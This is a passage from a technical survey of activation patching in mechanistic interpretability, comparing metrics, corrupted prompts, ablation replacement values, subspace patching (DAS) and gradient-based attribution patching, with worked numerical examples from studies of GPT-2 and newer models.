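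Probability can also miss negative components, such as head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the model gives the original answer "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no effect can be lower than −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the threshold for a negative detection is 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To cross it, a head would have to remove nine-tenths of the probability that the corruption left. Head 11.10 removed nearly three-quarters, scoring −0.022, so it is missing from that row of the table.

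The effect is sizable in logits. Taking the averages at face value, a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 lowers the log odds by about 1.3, enough to take an answer from 50% to 21%.

How far a negative head can lower the probability of "Mary" depends on the corruption. Corrupting the prompt with noise left that probability at 0.13, and the probability metric detected both Negative Name Mover Heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead put three unrelated names into the sentence, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the metric detected neither head, while the logit difference still could. Noising should largely avoid this floor because it starts from the clean run, where "Mary" has a probability of about 0.48, and removing a head that opposes "Mary" raises it.

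Dividing by a very small probability can also inflate patching scores. One earlier study of arithmetic divided the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak that this metric gives with token replacement, and traced it to the small denominator. The distortion is much weaker with noise, because the right answer keeps a higher probability.

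*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses the logit difference for patching because it varies more smoothly and gives a more stable normalised score. It then averages the scores, weighting each by its absolute value so that many near-zero scores do not dilute a strong one. For example, one score of +0.9 and nine of −0.1 have a plain mean of 0 but a weighted mean of (0.81 − 0.09) / 1.8 = +0.4.

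The basic logit difference also requires single-token answers. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read numbers off bar charts, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each number and compares the totals. The models in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compare texts, so there is no next token to score. The paper's main metric is the share of cases in which the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one. This score stays between 0 and 1 even when the clean and corrupted runs nearly tie, but a patch that barely restores the correct order counts as much as one that closes the whole gap.

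### What KL divergence gains and loses

KL divergence compares the whole output with the clean run's, so it works for tasks with no obvious wrong answer. It also counts deviations in either direction. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and a clean logit difference of +3. Noising one component lowers the difference to +1.5, and noising another raises it to +5. The KL divergence is 0.08 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Measured as drops in logit difference, the effects are +1.5 and −2, which can partly cancel when a circuit leaves out both components. KL divergence is less likely to obscure the two omissions.

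KL scores lose the sign that would show whether a component helps or hinders the right answer. Both components in the example score above zero, although one helps and the other hinders. Denoising can produce negative KL scores, but a negative score means that the patch moved the output further from the clean output, not necessarily away from the clean answer. A patch that made the model more confident in the right answer than it was in the clean run would score lower than one that restored the clean output exactly.

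Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally, as an example of a change unrelated to the task. A patch that alters this head's output changes the KL divergence but not the logit difference.

The metrics often identify the same components as important. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with another token, KL divergence and the logit difference detected the same seven heads. When they corrupted the first two names instead, both metrics detected all three Name Mover Heads, but only the logit difference detected the Negative Name Mover Heads.

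*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal in language models, notes that a connection can score high on plain divergence from the corrupted output even if it moves the output away from both the corrupted and the clean distributions. Its alternative metric is the divergence from the corrupted output minus the divergence from the clean output, so a high score requires the output to be closer to the clean run. The results differed little from those with the logit difference, which the study kept as its main metric.

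*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, rounding turned some very small probabilities into exact zeros, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Where KL divergence worked as a metric, the conclusions were not qualitatively different.

### Each corrupted prompt asks its own question

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list what various changes to "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" would trace:

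| Change | Names in the corrupted sentence | What the patch traces |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| The other name occurs twice | John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and position |
| The two names trade places throughout | Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object's name, since its position stays the same |
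| No name occurs twice | John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| All names new and different | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components involved |

A head that tracks only the position of the indirect object could score high in the second row and zero in the third, and both scores would be correct.

In their main experiments, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" and detected S-Inhibition Heads, an Induction Head and at most one Name Mover Head. When they changed the first two names instead and used the logit difference as the metric, they detected all three Name Mover Heads, both Negative Name Mover Heads and no other heads.

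They explain that this corruption traces the names themselves, and the mechanism supports this explanation. Once "Mary" is gone from the sentence, a restored S-Inhibition Head can still direct the Name Mover Heads to the right position, but they will copy the random name they find there. Restoring a Name Mover Head brings back its clean output, which already contains "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads play the same role in the clean run of both experiments, and they look irrelevant in the second only because of its corrupted sentence.

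Some newer studies use more than one kind of prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions and notes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. It therefore uses two corrupted prompts, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. *What Drives Representation Steering?* found circuits with several kinds of prompt data. No kind consistently gave the most faithful circuits, so the study used the circuits from all of them.

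### Windows of layers

The factual-recall experiments above restored several MLP layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. Zhang and Nanda checked what joint patching adds by patching the layers one at a time and summing the effects over the same window. For example, for layer 4 and a window of five, they added the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. If the layers acted independently, the sum would equal the effect of the joint patch.

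With noise corruption and probability as the metric, patching all the layers in a window together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, for windows of three, five and ten layers respectively. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes of the excess. Patching a whole window stops corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it, and the layers may carry out a step together that none can do alone. In the second case, the joint effect is real, as with the inputs to an AND gate, but it is a mistake to credit it to the layer at the centre of the window. Some of the excess may also come from the metric, since probability can make independent effects look dependent. The metric can't explain all of it, because the excess was typically at least 20% across all the combinations they tried,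 including those with the logit difference.

Meng and colleagues' original experiments corrupted the prompt with noise, used probability as the metric, and patched windows of layers. In GPT-2 XL, noise and windows both raise the highest score across layers, and using probability gives relatively more weight to the last subject token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* patches single layers as well as windows of two and four layers, so readers can check how much of an effect depends on the window.

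### Noising and denoising in newer models

Zhang and Nanda left the comparison with noising to others. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) patched Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in both directions in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The model had to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one years later, and the 71 prompt pairs differed in how they framed time. The scores are normalised logit differences.

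The attention output of layer 24 had the largest effect. Noising it closed about 0.56 of the gap between the two runs, 0.39 more than denoising, so the denoising score was about 0.17. In the residual stream at layers 20 to 23, the noising and denoising scores differed by up to about the same amount. For the attention output of layer 25, denoising had the larger effect, by 0.11.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this difference a "redundancy gap" and read a high value as a sign of redundant encoding. By the gate arithmetic, however, a high noising score with a low denoising score indicates an AND gate, while the redundant inputs of an OR gate score low under noising.

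They also examined a single pair. The clean prompt contained a sentence with an eight-month deadline, and the model chose $20,000 in six months. Without that sentence, it chose $500,000 in ten years. Denoising the residual stream took effect one or two layers earlier than noising, so the clean choice was easier to restore than to break. The paper presents this as consistent with the averages over all pairs, but those averages show the reverse. In layers 24 and 25, the denoising score reached about 1.4, so the patched model favoured the early payment more strongly than the clean model did.

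The same paper reports gradient estimates for these prompts, but their ranges don't reflect the relative sizes of the measured effects. In the measured patches, noising had a larger effect than denoising in the most important attention layers. The ranges of the estimates suggest the reverse. Leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end, the denoising estimates run up to about 1.2, roughly thirty times the limit of about ±0.04 for the noising estimates.

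In a second experiment, the model had to say whether a goal was short-term (cooking dinner for the family) or long-term (becoming a top chef). Rios-Sialer and colleagues denoised 160 pairs twice, once with the short-term goal as the clean prompt and once with the long-term goal. By the logit difference, the two versions recovered at nearly the same pace and never differed by more than 0.06. The gap was larger in the log probability of the wrong answer. By layer 24, the patch had achieved 0.47 of the full suppression of "long" when "short" was right, but only 0.23 of the suppression of "short" when "long" was right. The model answered "short" in all 15 of its mistakes on unambiguous goals, which fits this pattern, though the experiment does not establish that the slower suppression causes them.

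Exchanging the two prompts also turns denoising into noising. Running the model on the long-term prompt with an activation inserted from the short-term one is denoising if we call the short-term prompt clean, and noising if we call the long-term prompt clean. The computation and the normalised logit difference are the same in both cases. Zhang and Nanda used both prompts of each fact pair in both roles, so their averages for token replacement on factual recall mix the two directions.

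Current practice does not always separate noising from denoising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, noises by default and offers denoising as an option. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches in both directions but reports only the mean of the two normalised scores. That mean would be 0.5 for an input to an AND gate (1 when noised, 0 when denoised), an input to an OR gate (0 when noised, 1 when denoised), and one of two equal inputs that are added together.

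## Experiments that change the replacement value or the normalisation

Researchers often want to know what a model would do without a component, so they ablate it, which means replacing its activation with zeros, an average or some other stand-in. Later components still receive the stand-in as input, so the score depends partly on its value.

### What each value removes and leaves

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over a set of reference prompts and its deviation from that mean on the current prompt. Zero replacement removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the deviation. The other common values can be described in a similar way:

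| Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | Nothing, even if later components rely on the usual average |
| Mean over reference prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts | Whatever they share |
| Value from a matched corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | What they share, plus the corrupted prompt's own information |
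| Value from a random prompt of the same task | Whatever is specific to the current prompt | What the task's prompts share, plus the random prompt's information |
| Noise | More or less of the original value, depending on its strength | Random content, and a trace of the original if the noise is added to it |
| Optimised constant | Whatever is specific to the current prompt | The fixed value that disturbs the output least |

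Papers call both kinds of value from another prompt "resampled".

The choice of replacement value can change the sign of a score even in a linear model. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 3 on the corrupted prompt and 6 on average over the reference prompts, and no later component reads its output. If the score is the clean logit difference minus the patched one, it is +5 when the head's output is replaced with zero, +2 with the corrupted value and −1 with the mean. All three scores are correct, but each is relative to a different baseline.

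*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero as the replacement value anyway, because the mean replacements it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

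Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models doing off-by-one addition, where the right answer is one more than the true sum. When the researchers ablated a group of heads, the models stopped adding the extra one. Accuracy on the off-by-one answers fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary sums rose to 100%, whether the replacement values were zeros, means or values chosen separately for each prompt.

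Rankings of components can be more sensitive to the replacement value. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone and checked whether the known backup heads came out near the top. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random numbers matched to the usual mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. Their conditional method, which looks for heads that matter once others are ablated, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four, so the choice of method affected the detection of backup heads more than the replacement value did.

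### Re-testing a published circuit

Faithfulness scores involve many replacements at once, because everything outside the circuit gets a new value. Miller and colleagues list six choices that such a test requires:

1. How finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into neurons.
2. Whether to replace a component's output for all its readers (a node), for one reader (an edge), or along one whole path from input to output.
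3. Which replacement value to use.
4. Whether to replace it at every token position or only at some.
5. Whether to noise a clean run or denoise a corrupted one.
6. Whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then re-tested the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues had reported to recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. The original test replaced each node's activation with its mean over prompts with unrelated names, and left the circuit's heads unchanged only at the positions where the circuit uses them.

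| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Edges | Substantially higher |
| Mean values | Resampled values | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Only the circuit's positions kept | All positions of the circuit's heads kept or replaced together | Lower |
| About seven prompts per template for the mean | More prompts | Rises steadily with the number |
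| Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The circuit's score also depended on the order of the names, and was higher when the subject's name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when the indirect object's did.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections and token positions, so a test that uses connections at specific positions represents their hypothesis best. The median score in that test was well above 100%. Replacing everything outside the circuit therefore raised the logit difference, so the omitted connections together reduced the model's preference for the right answer under this replacement. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections if they had seen that score first.

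The average also hides large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Small denominators can explain the few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but such a wide spread in the middle half suggests that the circuit often does better or worse than the model. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating circuits in the worst case as well as on average.

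A small denominator can make the sign of a normalised score misleading. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) looked for circuits behind three measures of how useful a training example is. It set 250 connections to zero for each measure, and for one measure a normalised score was negative. The paper attributes the negative score to an unstable denominator. Without normalisation, the same ablation changed the examples' scores substantially and disrupted their order, so the connections did matter.

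Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes the descriptions of Python functions in a 4-layer model. When they tested it edge by edge, it performed much better with means than with resampled values. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B. When they replaced the whole model's activations with means, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampled values it was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resampled values. This doesn't refute the original study, whose aim was to find where the model recalls the fact, not to describe the full circuit.

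Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built circuits for the Python task using corrupted values, then tested them with mean values. Accuracy was 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits that still worked after the replacement value changed generally kept most of the model's connections, as expected if each additional replacement adds some disturbance.

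In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from when the replacement values were resampled, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. With means it was not significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared, even reversing in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The paper concludes that the advantage depends on the resampled activations and does not reflect real specialisation. It also found that, in models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing nodes left an accuracy of 35–90%, while zeroing edges left at most 0.5%. Edges had given the higher scores for the indirect object circuit with mean values, so neither choice always gives higher scores.

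A high score can come from removing interference. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, tested each set of heads by zeroing all the others. In Llama-3B, a comparison set called "Near-zero" retained the most accuracy on several languages, although zeroing that set did far less damage than zeroing the discovered circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or that the heads were redundant.

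### A connection that carries only position

When nobody knows the true circuit, it is hard to tell which of two conflicting scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One such model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

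One attention head in this model has a direct connection from the input, and it uses only the position of each token from that connection. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and the output doesn't change. Zero replacement removes the information and changes the output. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero replacement but not under resampling, although the program, weights and prompts are the same.

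This explains a puzzling result in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its search algorithm, ACDC, recovered the circuits of two compiled models perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with corrupted values (resampling). According to Miller and colleagues, the comparison favoured zeros because its "correct" circuits were the ones that zero replacement requires. When they used the circuits that resampling requires as the answer key, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered them perfectly with resampled values.

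The perfect scores with zeros thus give no general reason to prefer zeros in trained models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports a reason for caution about zeros. The searches were run on reset networks to check whether they would find circuits that don't exist. Two of the three algorithms could still improve their scores using zeros, while only one could using corrupted values, and only to some extent.

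ACDC never recovered the negative heads of the indirect object circuit when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Removing a negative head improves the logit difference, so ACDC prunes it under any replacement value that leaves its effect negative.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value is part of the definition of the task. A researcher can replace activations with zeros if the circuit should include the parts of GPT-2 small that make it expect a name next. Replacing them with means suits a researcher who takes that expectation as given and studies only how the model chooses between the names.

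### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a single standard instead. They ask how well the model could have done without the component, and replace its activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model's output closest to the original:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

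The average runs over the prompts of the task, and L is a measure of difference such as KL divergence. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the component's mean. The average difference that remains is the component's importance.

They argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, and this is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A resampled value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, as in the sports example, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components and so create a combination that never occurred in training.

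The optimal constant has the lowest loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. A random replacement, such as a value from a random prompt, is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and can't be lower than the optimal constant's. Since none of these replacements carries any information about the current prompt, Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal constant's to spoofing.

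They measured this for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task:

| Replacement | Loss with the optimal constant as a share of the loss with this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with matched corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt of the same task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
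| Matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this account, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from inserting the zero rather than from losing information. Activations from matched corrupted prompts come closest to the optimal constant. These prompts share most of their words with the clean prompt, so their activations rarely conflict with those of the other components, but the overlap may also leave in some of the information that the ablation should remove.

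The optimal constants also make sparse circuits look better. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than with matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random prompts. Under the other replacements, automated searches found circuits smaller than the one Wang and colleagues built by hand, with losses 84–85% lower, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size improved on the handmade one by only 29%. Li and Janson count this smaller improvement in favour of their method, because careful manual work probably found the important parts. This assumes the handmade circuit is nearly right, which the re-test by Miller and colleagues leaves open.

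In a second experiment, Li and Janson replaced the subject of a factual prompt with a trained constant instead of corrupting it with Gaussian noise. They tested GPT-2 XL on prompts held out from the constant's training. Restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

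Like noising scored with KL divergence, optimal ablation doesn't show whether a component helps or opposes the right answer. An experimenter could recover the sign by inserting the same constant and measuring the logit difference, but the proof covers only the loss for which the constant is optimal.

### Patching along a learned direction

Optimal ablation uses training to find the replacement with the smallest effect. A different group of methods uses training to find the part of an activation whose replacement has the desired effect, and these usually reward a large one. The best known is distributed alignment search (DAS). In its simplest form, it learns one direction d of length 1 and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it:

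patched activation = h + ((h′ − h) · d) d

Here h is the activation in the run being patched and h′ is the activation in the other run. A model may store a feature, such as a name's position, along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input x. The network has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every input. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

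Suppose x is 1 and the other run has an input of 5. Swapping all three units gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. We can instead patch only along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The runs differ along this direction because the first unit is larger by 4 in the other run. The patch adds half of that difference to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the full swap, although the patch leaves the working third unit unchanged and gives the dormant second unit a value that it never takes in an ordinary run.

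To test for this in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues looked for a representation of name position in the indirect object task. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, at the last token in layer 8, between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads. A successful patch should make the Name Mover Heads attend to the wrong name. Both sentences have the same right answer, so there is no systematic gap in logit difference between the two runs to divide by. Instead, they divided the fall in the logit difference by its original value. A score of 100% means the preference for the right name has gone, and a higher score means the model prefers the wrong one on average.

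| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that the layer's output reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part that its output ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

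Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference for that answer. Even the sign of the score therefore depends on how much of the activation the experimenter swaps. The layer has room for many such directions because it maps 3,072 hidden activations to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. Patching the two parts of the learned direction separately also has much less effect than patching them together, as the dormant-pathway explanation predicts.

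By contrast, patching only the part of the residual stream direction that later computation reads still scored 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as faithful to the model and argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They reproduced the low flip rate for the MLP layer, about 4%, but dispute what it means.

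One objection is that the test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third unit is clearly the correct explanation. Wu and colleagues split its direction into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the first part alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the correct direction appears to fail.

That calculation leaves the first part shorter than length 1, but Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line it spans, which means rescaling it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse, but in this network it gives an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here because a single output depends on only one direction. The copying network is therefore not evidence that the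 test rejects good directions. Makelov and colleagues call the roles of the three units artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange them.

Wu and colleagues also object to the metric, because the logit difference can halve while the model's behaviour hardly changes. This happens if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. They regard a flip rate of 4% as a failure to find anything. The example is fair, but the model is rarely that undecided. Its average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

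Wu and colleagues' strongest objection concerns a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such training may find a direction that just produces that pair's answer, so its success is little evidence of how the model stores facts. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. More generally, they expect activations to vary along directions that the next layer ignores, and would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the model's latent structure.

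### How the training objective inflates the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, set aside the question of what counts as an illusion and ask why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference h′ − h and g the gradient of the metric, which gives its sensitivity to each unit. For small changes:

- effect of swapping the whole activation ≈ g · Δ
- effect of patching along d ≈ (g · d)(d · Δ)

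If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number. The direction halfway between g and Δ has the largest effect.

The formulas are exact for the copying network because it is linear. With Δ = (4, 0, 4) and g = (0, 2, 1), swapping the whole activation raises the output by 4. Swapping only the best single direction raises it by about 8.3, and swapping the rest would lower it by about 4.3. Nothing in this network opposes the answer, and the decrease appears only because the split cuts across the units that compute it.

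The training objective determines whether DAS ends up at such a direction. DAS commonly uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable and so favours an effect larger than that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output, where swapping the whole activation reproduces the other run's output exactly. With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that targeted the whole activation's effect, and the learned direction's effect was typically within 3% of that target.

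Only the objective changed, so this comparison is strong evidence that the objective causes the excess. Overfitting, which Wu and colleagues blamed in the factual experiment, doesn't explain it. On new sentence templates for the indirect object task with two names, the learned direction still exceeded the whole in all 13 models tested. But the excess often disappeared when the test prompts differed more from the training prompts.

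Training the intervention isn't necessary either. In six smaller models, Tanyel and Ayvaz tried two untrained directions: the difference between the average activations of two classes, and the average gradient. These directions had 0.88 and 0.93 times the total effect of the whole swap, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect.

In the same six models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though the whole swap had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Much of the excess came through attention, since freezing the later attention weights removed 58% of it but only 10% of the whole swap's effect.

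These results affect published comparisons. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute that lead to the excess rather than to better localisation. They also re-ran a sentiment direction that had scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B, at a site where the whole swap scores exactly 100%, and obtained 114.7%. The 95% range was 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%, so the direction might not score higher than the whole swap.

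A direction that scores higher than a swap of the whole activation isn't necessarily wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted scored 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Comparing the two scores shows how much of the direction's effect the network normally produces, but establishing whether the direction represents the intended feature requires separate evidence.

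## Gradient estimates compared with measured effects

Patching the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes little compute, but Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

### The formula and a wrong sign

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with an activation, stays constant over the whole patch. For denoising, let M(a) be the metric in the corrupted run when the component's activation is a. The measured effect is M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted). A first-order Taylor expansion, which follows the tangent to M at the starting point, gives

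estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · (gradient of M at a_corrupted)

For noising, the gradient comes from the clean run, and the difference is taken in the same order, so a positive score still means the clean value favours the clean answer. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. These three passes replace a separate patched run for each component.

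The estimate is exact if the metric M is linear in the activation a. If M is curved, even the sign can be wrong. Suppose a is a single number, 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, everything that differs between the prompts passes through it, and M(a) = 3a² − 2a. The metric is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, so the measured effect is +1 in both directions. The slope, 6a − 2, is −2 at the corrupted end and +4 at the clean end, so the estimate is −2 for denoising and +4 for noising. The denoising estimate has the wrong sign because M falls before it rises.

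Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared gradient estimates with measured effects in two models that control robots. They patched the residual stream of the module that generates movements, using changed instructions as corrupted prompts. The estimates closely tracked the measured effects in GR00T N1.7, but the correlation was 0.089 in π0.5. In one case in π0.5, the largest positive estimate corresponded to a negative measured effect.

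### An early check

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching estimates with measured effects for the connections of the 4-layer model that completes Python comments. The R² was 0.27, so a straight line fitted to the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. The slope was 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

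The slope alone doesn't support that conclusion, because its low value mostly reflects poor agreement on individual connections. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, which makes the ratio about 1.02, so the estimates and the measured effects were spread about equally widely.

Some estimates were clearly too large, though. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of an outlying connection from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply and then flattened, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. The curve M(a) = 1 − e^(−a) has this shape. If a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, the measured effect is +0.95. The gradient at the corrupted end gives an estimate of +3, about three times too large, while the gradient at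 the clean end gives +0.15, about six times too small. Curvature like this could explain why the denoising estimates for Qwen3-4B covered a much wider range than the noising estimates.

Syed and colleagues also note that noising estimates don't work with KL divergence. The divergence from the clean output is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient there, and therefore every estimate, is zero. Denoising estimates avoid this problem because they use gradients from the corrupted run.

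### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses, and found two common causes.

Gradient estimates can miss large effects when attention is saturated. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the query or key behind it, but a patch can change the query or key enough to shift the weight substantially. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one of them a weight of 0.999. If a patch lowers that token's attention score (the input to the softmax) by 10, its weight falls to 0.04, whereas the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.01. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the reverse case, in which a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), or 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

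To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt pair about cities and countries, this change accounted for most of the improvement in the estimates for attention components.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +6 and an indirect effect of −5.7, for a total of +0.3. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is +0.015, and the component drops far down the ranking. If the overestimate is 10%, the estimated total is −0.27, which has the wrong sign.

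GradDrop corrects for this cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. When the blocked layer carries the cancelling path, the estimate reveals the effect that the cancellation hid. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates. AtP\* is attribution patching with both fixes.

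Kramár and colleagues cite the ratio of direct effect to total effect as evidence that cancellation was the cause. The three neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The two high ratios fit the explanation, since the indirect effect must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel. Two of its indirect paths may have cancelled each other, but the ratio can't show that.

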